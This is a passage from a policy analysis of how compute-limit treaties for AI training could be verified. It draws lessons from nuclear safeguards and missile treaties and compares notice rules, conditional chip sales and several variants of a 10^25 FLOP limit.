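*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the lead author of the four-check scheme, found that no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Inspection therefore seems to have worked well at the sites inspectors visited. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities elsewhere while they had comprehensive agreements, and the inspections failed to reveal them.

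Iraq ran part of its secret nuclear programme in buildings next to declared facilities, and this came to light only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. A list of AI data centres should therefore define each site by its whole campus and power supply, not by a single building.

According to experts Baker cites, the negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would spot secret facilities and report them, and that most states would find it too hard to produce weapons material on their own. They also thought wider access was politically unacceptable. The Additional Protocol of 1997 widened access, but it has had few serious tests, and the IAEA still relies heavily on tips from intelligence agencies to know where to look.

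Under the powers states had given the IAEA, its board could adopt some fixes for the gap by majority vote, but others needed ratification by each state, took years longer and still do not apply everywhere. An AI treaty that begins with 100 sites should let its governing body add more sites by vote.

Inspectors would see a failure at a listed site as unexplained chip-hours or unregistered chips. Their results would not reveal a failure at an unlisted site, so governments would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers or the appearance of a model that no listed site could have trained.

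### How missile treaties dealt with hidden missiles

The INF Treaty and New START also sent inspectors only to declared sites. Each dealt with hidden missiles differently.

The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one after the deadline for destroying them would have exposed a violation. Baker adds that a state would have had to flight-test banned missiles to maintain or improve them, and radar can detect flight tests. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile, but not until 26 years after the treaty took effect. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations.

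New START allowed each side up to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, carrying up to 1,550 warheads by its counting rules, so finding a missile did not by itself prove a violation. According to *New START* by Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and its owner had to report when it moved or changed status. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year to declared sites, of which Russia initially had 35, and check what they found against the records. Each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find anything elsewhere.

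The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* says large-scale construction of missile silos is now nearly impossible to hide from satellites. But the treaties also made verification easier by leaving out what satellites could not count. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the treaties dealt mainly with weapons ready for launch, because a warhead in storage could not take part in a surprise attack. States could therefore tolerate a lot of uncertainty about stored warheads.

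An AI treaty could not safely ignore stored chips on the same grounds, because an owner could install them within weeks and train a model in secret. A hidden cluster also needs nothing like a flight test, since its engineers can check that it works from inside the building.

New START expired on 5 February 2026 because the two sides had not agreed on anything to replace it. It did not end because anyone had found hidden missiles. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal understanding to avoid drastic steps for six months. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was still no dialogue by August. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. A drafter can reduce the risk from such a lapse by making declarations and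 inspections continue for a fixed period after the limits expire.

### Require notice instead of forbidding large runs

Daley describes an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set size on chips the agreement covers. Both could keep developing AI, but neither would be taken by surprise. He calls this advance warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap".

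The agreement would still prohibit undeclared runs above the threshold, so certifying that both sides had complied would still require an upper bound. But a weaker bound would be enough. A state that can lawfully carry out any run by announcing it has less to gain from hiding one, and the other side can tolerate a higher chance of missing a run if the result is lost warning rather than a forbidden model. The drafter could avoid the upper bound altogether by requiring notice only from registered data centres, but the other side would then get no warning of runs anywhere else.

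The notice has to come well before the run, because a cluster of 300,000 H100s can do 10^25 FLOP in about a day. An announcement on the day the run starts would be almost useless. Thirty days' notice would give the other side time to ask questions, prepare its defences or start a run of its own.

New START relied on frequent notices. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 1,700 in the treaty's first 11 months, along with 33 inspections. The two sides also agreed to exchange data from up to five missile test flights a year. Neither needed this data to verify the treaty's limits, but Gottemoeller argues that the exchange was useful because it made each side's forces more predictable. The notices were credible partly because inspectors could visit the bases and check them. Notices of training runs would need similar checks.

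The main protection lost under a notice rule is the power to block a run. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a run above the monitoring threshold would need explicit approval from inspectors, could use only approved techniques, and would have to stop if the treaty's technical body found worrying behaviour. Under a notice rule, a side that considers the other's announced model catastrophic would have a month's warning but no legal right to prevent it. The announcement might also set off a race.

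Inspectors might catch a cheat by noticing a model that seems too capable for its declared training. Suppose a company releases a model that experts think took 10^26 FLOP to train, but the company has declared no run above 8 × 10^24. Better algorithms might explain the gap, or the model might do more computing each time someone uses it. Inspectors would still have good reason to ask for the company's records, but they wouldn't have this reason if the company kept the model secret.

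### Make benefits conditional on proof

States that control the supply of AI chips could sell them only to buyers who accept monitoring. They could also bar a company from selling AI services in their markets unless it proves that its data centres comply. The guarantee either rule needs is positive proof from each applicant. Those who refuse lose access to the chips or the market, and nobody has to show that they are hiding anything.

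This works only if applicants can prove they meet the condition. A buyer can show that all 10,000 chips in a shipment are in a monitored data centre and have not been used for prohibited training. If the seller instead demands proof that the buyer has no hidden chips anywhere, the rule again needs an upper bound on the buyer's total chips.

Several proposals take this approach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would not use their most advanced chips for excessively risky training and would restrict other states' access to those chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states build verification features into a significant share of their data-centre chips. If a state stopped proving compliance, the others would retaliate, probably by no longer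 complying themselves. That threat gives members a strong reason to stay, but carrying it out would destroy the agreement.

US export policy already has a precedent for conditional sales. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an arrangement that let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and argues for making safety features the condition instead. Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to share AI chips, provided the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They think verifying rules on what data centres compute would take about five years of serious preparation.

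The most obvious weakness is that a state can take the benefits and then leave the agreement. Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to make shared export controls robust against a country that later breaks the agreement. If a state received 500,000 H100s before withdrawing, it could do 10^25 FLOP in about 14 hours. Chips that stop working unless the supplier renews a licence every few months would reduce this risk, as long as the state could not bypass the licence check.

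The rule also doesn't protect against outsiders who can manage without the benefit. China already makes some of its own AI chips, and the more it makes, the less it loses by staying outside. A refusal to join or a missed report would at least be public, but smuggled chips would be harder to notice, and an outsider's secret projects even harder.

North Korea and Iran each made such a bargain, accepting inspections and limits on their nuclear activities in return for benefits such as oil or relief from sanctions. Both deals eventually collapsed, but Baker notes that the two states complied for years, which probably slowed their programmes. The provider of the benefits can also withdraw, as the United States did from the Iran deal.

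### Whether chips are easier to count

Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. The preparation includes developing secure ways to inspect chips without revealing their owners' secrets and setting up an initial inspection system that can expand. The comparison is most encouraging for known chips and mixed for hidden ones.

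| | AI chips | Weapons-usable nuclear material | Missiles and launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | A few factories make most advanced chips | Mines and processing plants in many countries | Specialised factories |
| Identification | Serial numbers and signed reports | Weighing, measuring and sealing | Identifiers that inspectors can read |
| Signs of hidden activity | Heat and power use, which resemble those of ordinary businesses | Distinctive particles | Silo construction and flight tests |
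| Useful life | About three to six years | Thousands of years for plutonium | Decades |

New chips are easier to account for than some nuclear material. They are separate items with serial numbers, while some nuclear material passes through plants as liquid or powder, where small measurement errors add up. A hidden chip also wears out and is useful only while its owner supplies it with electricity, whereas plutonium can be stored for centuries.

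Once AI chips leave the factory, they compare less favourably with nuclear material. An inspector may find uranium particles from past enrichment by wiping a surface with a cloth, but chips may leave no such trace in a room that once held them. The IAEA also bases its work on fixed quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium for one weapon. Critics say that figure is too high, but it doesn't change, while the number of chips needed for a given model might fall by a factor of three each year.

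Permitted and prohibited work also look more alike. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons. They add that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would struggle to recruit people who can tell permitted work from prohibited work.

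### A 10^25 FLOP limit, changed five ways

Suppose states want an international ban on training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. A company in one of these states has a hidden cluster of 2,000 H100s, all made before the agreement. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster can reach the limit in about 145 days.

| Version of the rule | Does a 10^25 FLOP run on the hidden cluster break it? | What the verifier must establish |
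|---|---|---|
| Original: no training above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, once it passes the limit | No actor has about 1,600 hidden H100s |
| Higher limit: no training above 10^27 FLOP | No, and reaching the new limit would take about 40 years | No actor has about 160,000 hidden H100s, at one site or many |
| New chips only: chips made from 2028 must go to monitored sites and may not train above 10^25 FLOP | No, because the chips are older | Every new chip reached a monitored site and complied there |
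| Named sites only: no training above 10^25 FLOP at 100 listed data centres | No, because the cluster is elsewhere | The 100 sites are fully accounted for |
| Notice: 30 days' warning of any run above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, unless the company gives notice | Declarations are accurate, and undeclared runs are likely to be found in time |
| Conditional benefits: new chips go only to data centres that prove they train nothing above 10^25 FLOP | No, because the condition covers only data centres receiving new chips | Each recipient's proof is sound |

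The figures for the first two versions assume a 180-day run.

The rules on new chips, named sites and conditional benefits should count only operations on the covered chips or sites. Otherwise, the verifier would again need to know about compute elsewhere.

In every version, the hidden cluster can still produce the model if nobody finds it. If a single model trained with 10^25 FLOP could cause a catastrophe, none of the five changes adequately replaces the original limit. States would have to keep that limit, search as thoroughly as they could, and accept that they might miss a small cluster.

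To slow a race between large developers, a combination of changes would work better than any one alone. States could forbid training above 10^27 FLOP everywhere and require notice of runs between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP at registered sites. They could also send new chips only to monitored data centres in countries that accept those terms. They would then need to rule out hidden stocks above 160,000 H100s, assuming a 180-day run, instead of 1,600. If later searches and better records could rule out hidden stocks above 16,000, the parties could vote to lower the limit to 10^26 FLOP.
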